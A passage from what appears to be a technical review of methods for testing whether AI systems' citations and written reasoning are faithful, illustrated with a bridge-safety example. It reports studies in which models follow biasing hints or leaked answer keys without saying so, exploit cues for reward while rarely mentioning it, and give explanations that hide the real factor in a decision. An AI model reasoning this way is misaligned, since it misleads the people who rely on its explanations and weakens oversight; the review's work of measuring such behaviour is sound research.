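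The failure rate also depends on whether one counts citations or claims. Exame's *Perplexity erra um terço das fontes que cita como prova, diz estudo* (2026) reports on a consultancy's audit of two Perplexity models. Of 1,826 citations for claims containing numbers, 34.7% led to a page that didn't open or didn't contain the number. The failure rate per claim was lower, at 14.4%, because many claims had more than one citation. The 34.7% includes pages behind logins, paywalls and blocks on automated visitors, which made up 16.1% of the citations. Some of those pages may well contain the number.

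Low recall doesn't necessarily mean that a system invents things. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined research systems in which several language models pass notes to one another. They compared each model's output with its own input and sorted the errors into four types:

- The input doesn't support the sentence (a hallucination).
- The sentence relies on a note that had no citation.
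- The sentence relies on a cited note but has no citation itself.
- The sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of that model's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. If one component of a bridge system noted "no structural damage" without naming source A, and the next component copied the note, recall would fall even though the finding came from A.

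### How often automatic judges are wrong

Language models do much of this checking, and their reliability depends on the task. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model judge compared clinical claims with short verbatim quotes. It agreed with one human annotator on 91.4% of 70 pairs and with the other on 88.6%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Hwang and colleagues gave researchers 80 claims from long scientific reports, with excerpts from the cited papers. Their model judge agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim.

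In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. If the researchers were correct, the judge wrongly accepted about 26% of the claims (0.31 × 0.85) and wrongly rejected about 5%, so its citation recall would be about 22 percentage points too high.

Other judges are too strict. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five judges on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

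| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| Ragas | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

When all five judges checked the same set of answers from research assistants, the share of citations they flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also disagreed about which citations to flag. In comparisons among three of them, one judge accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another had flagged.

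Goo and colleagues attribute much of this range to strict judges rejecting good citations. But engineers can't use the table to correct the published rates. If DeBERTa-NLI had rejected 75% of supported citations in the assistants' answers, as it did in the labeled pairs, it would have reported a failure rate of at least 75%. It reported 18% at most, so it must have made mistakes far less often on the answers than on the labeled pairs. Engineers therefore have to measure a judge's errors on answers from the system they are testing.

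Goo and colleagues also propose a way to limit how many unsupported citations the system misses. The judge scores a set of citations that people have labeled unsupported, and the engineer uses those scores to set a threshold. With 99 such citations and a target of catching 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score, and the system flags every new citation at or below it. The method works only if the labeled failures resemble the new ones. A threshold calibrated on easy cases, in which the passage came from elsewhere in the same paper, caught 37% of the harder claims that people had labeled unsupported.

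### Did the system use the source?

A bridge system that answered from memory and then found A would pass every test of support. Wallat and colleagues therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it.

In 2024, researchers devised a planting test for that influence, based on the idea that a model should not cite irrelevant text. They took a short phrase from a statement in an answer by Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, and added it to a document that the model had not cited for that statement. Then they ran the model again. If it cited the altered document, this suggested that it attaches citations by matching words.

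Command R+ cited 12% of the altered documents (116 of 936) when they were chosen at random, and 57% when they were relevant documents it had previously left uncited. Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates the result because 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The experiment also had no control to show how often the model would have cited those documents anyway.

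### The planting test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the missing control. They gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with one citation. In one example, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

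They always planted the four consecutive words of the claim with the most letters. To score a run, they found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original claim and checked whether it cited the altered passage. Their measure subtracts the rate without planting:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

The main version of the test plants the words in a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. The control rate is zero by construction, because without the planted words the prompt is identical to the original, and the model, which always picks the most probable next token, repeats its original answer. On Natural Questions, planting the words moved the citation for 52 of 371 claims, an attributable rate of 14.0%.

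A second version replaces an uncited passage with one from another question before planting the words. The new passage might be cited even without them, so Khan and Bhuyan measured how often that happened as a control and found a rate of 0.2% (17 of 7,625).

The third version shows why a control is necessary. It plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the answer cited, so if the scorer counts a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited the passage in all 69 Natural Questions cases without planting. With planting, it cited the passage in 58 of them, or 84%. Without the control, that raw rate would look like rampant post-rationalization, but it is meaningless because the attributable rate is −15.9 points. When they counted only citations on the matching claim, the model cited the passage in 9 of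 69 cases with planting and none without, for an attributable rate of 13.0 points.

#### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on citations. The table gives the attributable rates for the main version of the test.

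| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

R-Search rose 3.0 points on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8), the only statistically significant difference from the original model. No agent improved detectably.

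Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing in citation faithfulness", but their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. On the first three sets, where the original model's rate was between 9% and 15%, an agent could have eliminated a third of the moved citations without the experiment reliably detecting it. On RAGTruth, the original rate was only 2.9%, so an improvement of 7 points was impossible.

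The comparison also used fixed passages, whereas the agents had learned to search for their own. This may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The two models' rates are therefore based on partly different questions. An agent might also cite differently when it chooses what to read.

### What a moved citation establishes

The Ledger experiment shows that four matching words can move a citation, so the wording of a passage affects which source the model names. It does not show where the original answer came from. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article about him, remembered it from training, or both, and the citation could have moved in any of these cases. The experiment therefore does not establish Khan and Bhuyan's claim that the model cited a source it did not use.

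Even in the second run, the model may have used the cartoon passage, which by then contained the words "Heath Ledger plays the" in a text about the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing such a passage could count as obeying the instruction to answer only from the passages. They did not read a sample of the moved citations to see how often this explanation fits.

A citation that stays in place is little evidence of faithfulness either. A model could answer from memory and then cite the passage closest in meaning to its answer, and the four pasted words would not change that citation. The 14.0% rate therefore doesn't estimate how many citations are unfaithful, and the true share could be higher or lower.

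In the bridge case, an engineer could plant "found no structural damage" in log B. If the system then cites B for the inspector's finding, its citations depend on wording. To test whether the verdict depended on that finding, the engineer has to change the finding itself, for example by replacing it with a cracked bearing in all three of A, C and D. If the system still declares the bridge safe, the verdict probably didn't rest on the inspector's finding.

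### Controls to copy and mistakes to avoid

Khan and Bhuyan took three precautions, besides the control, that an engineer running a planting test should copy. They chose their main measure before scoring any results. They gave every model the same passages and the same prompt. When calculating uncertainty, they treated all the claims from one question as a group, because claims that share a prompt and an answer are not independent.

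Their design lacks two useful controls. Removing the planted words removes the match with the claim, but it also removes an odd fragment at the end of the passage, which might attract a citation by itself. Planting four unrelated words in the same place would separate the two effects. The second control would be to vary the position of the planted words, which always went at the end.

Several mistakes can distort the results of either stage:

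- **Keeping only the runs in which the planted words reappear.** Wallat and colleagues relied on such runs to match statements. Khan and Bhuyan found that the words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted, simply because the model wrote them in the first place.
- **Treating one set of questions as typical.** The original Qwen model's rate was five times as high on HAGRID as on RAGTruth.
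- **Showing the judge only the beginning of a source.** Goo and colleagues warn that this inflates the share of unsupported citations severalfold, because the supporting passage may come later.
- **Publishing a support rate without naming the judge and the unit.** A reader can't compare 34.7% of citations with 11% of claims, or a lenient judge's figure with a strict one's.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. The model might then learn to ignore phrases pasted at the end of a passage while still attaching citations to answers it already had. The planting test would no longer detect this problem, so the engineer would need a different test, such as changing the fact in the cited passage.

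## Checking the written reasoning

A rationale can cite all its sources correctly and still misreport why the system reached its answer. An engineer can test for this without access to the model's internals by changing the system's input or its written reasoning and seeing how the answer responds. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the main versions of this approach to two papers from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added a biasing cue to the prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and found that models followed such cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, put mistakes in it or reworded it, and found that its effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks.

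The table lists five tests and what their results mean for the inputs tested.

| Test | What the engineer does | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Adds a remark that pushes towards one answer, then looks for it in the reasoning | The reasoning reports this influence, though it may omit others | The reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer |
| Truncation or corruption | Shortens the reasoning or puts a mistake in it, then has the model answer | The answer depends on the written text | The answer didn't need the text, which may still be an accurate description |
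| Counterfactual edit | Changes a fact that the rationale presents as decisive | The answer depends on that fact | Something else was enough to produce the answer |
| Simulatability | Has an observer predict other answers with and without the rationale | The rationale contains information about the system's behavior | The rationale is uninformative or misleading about those cases |
| Sufficiency | Varies whatever the rationale leaves open | The stated reasons are enough to fix the answer | An unstated factor also matters |

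### Adding a cue

In the bridge example, the engineer could take a prompt that produced the answer "keep it closed" and add "The mayor expects the bridge to reopen this week". If the system now answers "safe to reopen" but its reasoning discusses only the inspection and the sensors, the reasoning fails the test. If the answer stays the same, the case is not scored, because the reasoning need not mention a remark that had no effect.

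In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied this test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of cue. Young reports that when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports rates below 20% for the same work. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit such cues for reward, the models mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

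Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models from nine families, with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong option. One cue only reordered the options, and it rarely worked. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the other five. It uses the two scoring methods compared earlier: a separate model that judged whether the cue had served as a reason, and a phrase search backed by a panel of models.

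| Cue | Answers changed | Acknowledged, separate judge | Acknowledged, search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

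Young concludes from the judge's scores that models are least open about social pressure and most open about breaking rules. The other method does not support this ordering, since it ranks models as most open about the professor's opinion and least open about the metadata.

Under the separate judge, acknowledgment rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained only about 7% of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge defined acknowledgment more broadly. An acknowledgment rate therefore depends on the cues and the judge as well as the model, so a rate measured in one setting shouldn't be applied to another.

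Young also searched the reasoning traces and the final responses separately for telltale words, which appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He describes this as suppression, but a response to a multiple-choice question may be too short to repeat the reasoning. Either way, an engineer who sees only the bridge system's final rationale could miss an influence that appears in the trace.

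*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three closed models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, by adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical examination questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

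They also tried a subtler cue, giving the models three examples in which the correct answer was always option B. The models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of the questions that followed. They never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, but this omission doesn't make the explanations unfaithful, because the pattern had hardly any effect on the answers.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues) argues that the cue test no longer works on leading models because cues no longer sway their answers, and notes that Anthropic retired the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The medical results suggest that this claim is too broad, since a blunt hint still changed the answers of all three models. Following the hint may even have been sensible, as the models had no reason to think the person asking was wrong. But the objection does apply to any single cue, and a test built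 on one can stop being informative when a new model is released.

The test also needs a control, which it often lacks. Young compared each run containing a cue with a single run without one. On a hard question, almost any added sentence might change the answer, so some of the 10,276 changes may have had little to do with the cue's content. An engineer should try an irrelevant sentence of similar length and see how often the answer changes to the same option.

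### Cues inside retrieved documents

When a system answers from several sources, those sources are likely to contain biasing remarks. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location of a cue matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*. They wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and added evidence of the user's leanings, for example liberal or conservative. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. They placed the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

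They applied a stricter standard than most cue tests. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, because a model can mention a preference in passing and never record that it acted on it. They calculated three rates:

- the cue-following rate (CFR), the share of answers that take the side the cue favors;
- the verbalized commitment rate (VCR), the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision to tailor;
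- the unverbalized adoption rate, which combines the two:

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning states the decision in 40% of those, the unverbalized adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

All 15 open models (4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters) stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. In every model, unverbalized adoption was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for cues from tools.

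Some of this cue-following may be coincidence. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would agree with it half the time. The measured cue-following rates were between 0.43 and 0.58. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue, but the model may still lean one way in those cases. If cues from tools had less influence, faithful reasoning would mention them less often.

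In the bridge example, the engineer can move the remark about the mayor from the question to news story C and compare the results. An instruction to state how each source shaped the answer is also worth trying, but its effects are unpredictable. In the experiment, a similar instruction narrowed the gap between user and tool cues for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unverbalized adoption *rose* for user cues.

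Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored. Given the context, the answer and the reasoning, it had a 71% to 73% chance of ranking a tailored answer above an untailored one, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the reasoning added only 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points for cues from the user, and made no detectable difference for cues from tools. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

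### What an unmentioned cue proves

Barez and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a faithful chain of thought has to identify the causally important factors. In their reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often omit cues but deny that this proves unfaithfulness. Their main experiments used three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of cue. In every combination, the cue test classified at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. They offer three pieces of evidence that the label "unfaithful" is too harsh, and report that their findings also hold for larger models and for models trained to reason.

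Replacing the failed chains of thought with three dots and asking for the answer again changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The models had therefore used these chains, even though the chains omitted the cue.

They also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the cue. With n responses that followed the cue, of which c mentioned it, this is

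$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. For the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava infer that the omissions were often a matter of compression, because the model could produce a chain that mentioned the cue. But a small chance per response is enough to give this result. If each response mentioned the professor 13.4% of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.866^16, or about 0.90. A user normally sees one response, and in this example it would omit the professor 87% of the time. For the other two cues, which were metadata and a visual marker, extra responses hardly helped.

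The third piece of evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates out the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step. Researchers used it to find that a cue can influence the answer through the chain of thought, even when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. In the bridge case, the remark about the mayor might lead the system to write a paragraph about sensor drift, and that paragraph might then lead it to answer "safe". The answer would depend on the paragraph, so the paragraph would not be a justification added afterwards.

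It would still mislead the engineer, who would learn that drift mattered but not why the system had brought it up. The cue test counts only cases in which the cue changed the answer, so the omitted influence is never minor. Zaman and Srivastava are right that not mentioning the cue doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer, but the reasoning still left out a cause the engineer needed to know about. Barez and colleagues worry about this kind of omission.

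The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. In their account, Barez and colleagues value chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and also want causal checks. Both positions lead to further tests of the reasoning, and they differ mainly on how much a failed cue test should count.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

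The three-dots test comes from a family of tests by Lanham and colleagues. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes between removing reasoning, which tests whether the model needs it, and inserting an error, which tests whether the reasoning constrains what follows. A model may need its reasoning but recover from an inserted error, or it may manage without any reasoning but follow whatever text is there.

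Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, used four versions:

- keep only the first third of the reasoning;
- replace every character with a dot;
- replace one word with its opposite;
- reword the first three quarters and let the model write the rest.

They measured how far each change lowered the log-probability of the original answer, as leave-one-out ablation does for sources.

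In the bridge case, the engineer could change "sensors of this type tend to drift after long use" to "sensors of this type stay accurate after long use" and have the model continue from there. If the probability of "safe to reopen" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 (a drop of 1.10 in natural log), the answer depended on that sentence. If the probability stays at 0.9, the model would have called the bridge safe whatever it had written about the sensors.

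Resck and colleagues gave four small open models the same questions in eight languages. On questions of knowledge, changing one word of the model's reasoning affected the probability of the answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. Their explanation is that a model can often produce the answer in English from its training, without using its reasoning, but has to rely on the reasoning in Yoruba, for which much less training text exists. The difference between languages was smaller for mathematics and logic, where a model has to work out the answer in any language.

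Only 35% of the models' responses in Yoruba were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the valid Yoruba responses may be unusual. The results were similar when the comparison included only questions that a model had answered validly in both languages. On knowledge questions, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For mathematics and logic, the figures were 73 and 40.

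The engineer has to run the test to find out whether the bridge system depends on its reasoning. Although no model can recall from training whether this bridge is safe today, the system could still copy "fit for traffic" straight from report A.

The edits can go wrong. Lanham and colleagues intended rewording to preserve the meaning, so it shouldn't change the answer if the chain of thought is faithful. In Resck and colleagues' version, rewording altered the text so much that it changed the answer twice as often as deliberate mistakes did, and they reclassified it as a form of corruption. An engineer who hadn't checked the reworded text would have wrongly concluded that the models were sensitive to style.

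#### Removing one step at a time

Afolabi and colleagues ran a finer version of the test on the medical questions. For each step in a model's explanation, they blanked out the corresponding material and ran the model again. About 10% of these removals changed the answer, which Afolabi and colleagues take as evidence that the steps often did not determine the predictions.

The experiment doesn't quite test that, because it removed the material from the question rather than from the chain of thought, so the model could write new reasoning from what was left. The result therefore concerns the facts that the explanation mentions and is closer to source ablation. It also shares ablation's weakness with copied sources. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that removing one step can't show whether the step was unnecessary or the remaining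 text duplicates it.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but their own accuracy figures contradict this. ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 2 points from a baseline of 92%. The reported rates imply that removals spoiled roughly 5% of the right answers and corrected about a third of the wrong ones. But only eight answers were wrong to begin with, so removals spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected.

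#### Reliance on the right steps

Changing one step shows whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the model uses each step the way the text presents it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) tests this by drawing a graph of which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measuring how much the earlier steps help to predict the later ones under the model. The paper splits this total, D, into D₂, which comes from the supporting steps, and D₁, which comes from everything else the model had written. It measures unfaithfulness as the share D₁/D.

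Suppose the bridge system's written reasoning includes a passing remark that three sources agree, but presents the verdict as following from the inspection and the sensor drift. If the verdict depends heavily on that remark, D₁ is large. On mathematical and multi-step questions, less faithful final answers tended to come with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but faithfulness had no consistent relation to whether the answer was right. So even if the system has a good record on past bridges, an engineer can't conclude that it relied on the reasons it gave.

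A failed truncation test should be reported cautiously, because the reasoning may still describe correctly how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that models often continue to write reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, and cutting this extra text does not change the answer. The same paper cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, which is a reason to be more confident after a pass. How faithfulness varies with model size is unsettled. According to the paper, Lanham and colleagues' results show less faithfulness in larger models, while *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) claims that larger models follow their written steps more.

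### Reversing the reading that decided the answer

Cues and corrupted reasoning are both artificial. An engineer can instead base the test on the rationale itself. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes building an altered prompt from the factors treated as decisive in the chain of thought. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model answers the new prompt as the reasoning implies it would.

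Suppose the bridge system now answers "keep the bridge closed" and writes, "The inspector (A) found no damage, but the sensor log (B) shows strain above the limit, and this reading decides the matter." The engineer can test this claim as follows.

1. Run the original prompt 20 times and count how often the answer is "closed".
2. Reverse the reading. If the limit is 400 units and the log peaks at 520, lower all the readings in proportion so that they peak at 280. Correct any sentence that repeats the old figure, and leave A, C and D alone.
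3. Run the edited prompt 20 times.
4. As a control, change something in the log that the rationale doesn't rely on, such as the sensors' serial numbers, and run that version 20 times.
5. Read the new rationales as well as the new answers.

The table shows three possible results, with the number of "closed" answers out of 20.

| Original | Serial numbers changed | Reading reversed | What follows |
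|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 2 | The answer depended on the reading, as the rationale claimed |
| 18 | 17 | 17 | The reading didn't decide the matter |
| 18 | 6 | 4 | The answer changes with almost any edit, so the test is uninformative |

In the second case, the system may keep bridges closed out of general caution. The high reading may have contributed, but the bridge would have stayed closed without it, so describing it as decisive in the rationale was wrong.

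The first case is good evidence for the rationale, but it doesn't show how the system used the reading. The system may have reacted to a phrase such as "limit exceeded" without comparing any numbers. The engineer can check this by removing the phrase and trying peaks of 390 and 410. If the system decides by comparing the reading with the limit, its answer should change between the two. If it also allows a safety margin, its answer will change at a lower reading, and the rationale should have mentioned the margin.

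The new rationales matter because the edit removes the conflict between A and B. In an accurate rationale, the system would write that the log now supports reopening. If it reopens the bridge but still writes that the strain is above the limit, its explanation is wrong even though its new answer is right.

### Predicting the system's other answers

A simulatability test covers the whole rationale, unlike a reversal, which tests one claim at a time. In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues published the largest simulatability test described here, with 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

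The questions came from seven tables of data, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In a typical question, the model reads a patient's profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its prediction. The experimenters then looked in the same table for a similar patient who differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Using real records avoids the incoherent cases that automatic edits can produce. The experimenters collected 7,000 such pairs, 1,000 from each table.

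Five models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. Each one saw the first patient, the model's answer and the second patient, and predicted the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

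Acc is the observers' average accuracy. Dividing by the room for improvement makes scores comparable across models that are easy or hard to predict. For example, suppose observers correctly predict the bridge system's answers in 70 of 100 altered cases without its rationales and 79 with them. The NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the rationales removed 30% of the errors. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the rationales misled the observers on balance.

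All 18 models scored above zero, from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, the explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The results depended strongly on the subject, with an average NSG of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Larger Qwen models gave more informative explanations than smaller ones, but the closed models showed no clear trend with size.

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%, while the model's explanations reached 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for only part of the explanations' shortfall.

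#### Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

An explanation might help observers simply because it gives sensible reasons, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's | Difference (points) |
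|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The models' own explanations did better in every family, and all the confidence intervals exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They mention two possible sources of this knowledge, introspection and facts that a model learned about itself in training.

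The advantage is real but small. Explanations by other models achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, even though those models had no access to the one they were explaining. Any capable model that saw the question and the answer could therefore have provided most of what helped the observers. A high NSG for the bridge system's rationales would show that they are useful for prediction, but the engineer would have to repeat the swap to find out whether they contain anything specific to the system.

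#### Explanations that mislead every observer

Some explanations are also much worse than the average. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation egregiously unfaithful if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate of such explanations was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, and its stated reason was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the experimenters exchanged the men and women, it swerved. The explanation never mentioned gender, and anyone who believed it would have predicted that the model would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question.

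Such cases of apparent bias were not typical. When the models predicted income, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have difficulty describing how they use technical concepts. If so, the rationale for a bridge might be least reliable about the strain readings, which the engineer most needs it to explain.

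Even at the best of these rates, about one explanation in 17 misled every observer. The paper also cautions that an average isn't enough for safety-critical uses, which need guarantees about the worst case. The experiments mainly involved short profiles and yes-or-no questions, so the figures may not apply to a system that weighs long, conflicting documents.

### Whether the stated reasons are enough

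Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, use a more demanding test and reach a less favorable conclusion. They call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output. To test this, they have the model generate alternative inputs that fit its explanation. If the explanation is sufficient, there should be little uncertainty about the output for these inputs. They find that explanations are generally insufficient, and that sufficiency is only weakly related to the model's size or accuracy.

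This is compatible with the positive results. An NSG of 11.0% to 36.5% means that reading the explanation improved the observers' predictions, but 63.5% to 89.0% of their errors remained.

The two tests also use different inputs. Mayne and colleagues used real records close to the original case, while Nguyen and colleagues used inputs that were likely under the model, given its explanation. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another, so a claim of sufficiency means little unless it specifies the inputs it covers.

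For the bridge, the engineer can keep every fact that the rationale gives as a reason and vary the rest. The original rationale relied on an inspection that found no damage and on above-limit strain readings from sensors that tend to drift. It omitted how far the strain was above the limit and when the inspector visited. If the system answers "safe" when the strain is 5% over the limit and "closed" when it is 60% over, the amount matters, and "the sensors tend to drift" was only part of the reason. A sufficient rationale would have added that the excess was small enough for drift to explain.

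If the system writes the alternative cases itself, as in Nguyen and colleagues' method, the cases will include only situations to which it assigns a high probability. An engineer could add cases from the city's inspection files, where a recent inspection and a badly overstressed deck may occur together more often than the system predicts.

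## Comparing rationales with the model's internals

Removing log B left the bridge system's answer unchanged, so the system may have either discounted the log or ignored it. Further behavioral tests can help show which, but two accounts of a system sometimes predict the same answer to every question an engineer is likely to ask. In that case, telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model.

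A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in every layer. The activations change with each prompt, but the model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed after training. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 activations per token in each, so a 1,000-token prompt about the bridge produces about 131 million activations. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers use four main methods to get evidence from the activations or the weights.

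| Method | What the engineer does | What a positive result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to read a variable from the activations | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Patching | Replaces some activations with those from another run | Those activations affect the answer | What exactly they represent |
| Attribution graph | Traces which internal features contributed to one answer | A route by which the model reached the answer | Whatever the graph leaves out |
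| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the knowledge behind a step of reasoning | The answer depended on that knowledge | Influences that the reasoning never mentions |

### Reading a variable with a probe

To find out whether the system registered the strain reading, the engineer could collect activations from many prompts, half with strain above the limit and half below, and train a classifier, or probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show that the model used it. For example, Pradhan and Goley's probe detected impossible confidence intervals almost perfectly within one scenario, although the models' answers rarely questioned them.

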